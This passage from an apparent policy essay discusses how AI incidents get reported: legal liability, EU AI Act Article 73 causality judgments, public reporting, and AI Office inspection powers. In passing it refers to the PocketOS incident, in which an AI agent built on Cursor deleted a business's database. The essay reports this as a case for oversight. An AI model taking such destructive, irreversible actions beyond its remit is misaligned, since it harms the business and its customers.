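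Lawyers may advise a company to write as little as possible if a report could become evidence against it. Allspaw makes a similar argument about punishing engineers. Laws can reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected. The US rule seems a fair compromise for incidents involving agents too, since PocketOS's customers, for example, should not lose a claim because someone reported the deletion to a regulator.

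The hardest objection to answer is that reporters decide for themselves whether AI was involved. Under Article 73, the duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and the provider judges this first. A provider that sincerely believes an incident was "user error, not AI error" could conclude it has nothing to report. Amazon, for example, called the outage that followed an AI tool's bad advice "unrelated to AI".

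If the outage itself triggers the duty to report, companies lose part of this discretion, because they can dispute the cause of a six-hour failure more easily than the failure itself. They lose more of it if the form asks about AI's involvement instead of the cause. Amazon could have answered "AI advised a person" and kept its view of what mattered most. A company could still answer "none found" after a careless search, so the form should also require it to list the records it checked.

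California's system accepts reports from members of the public as well as developers. Outside reports are useful because companies do not detect every incident automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But a customer usually sees only that a service has stopped, and is unlikely to know whether an agent stopped it.

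Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can check a company's answer by inspection. It can enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep documents. It can also fine the company for giving misleading information. These powers cover AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would not normally cover a company that builds its agent on someone else's model, such as Cursor in the PocketOS incident, or the business whose database the agent deleted.
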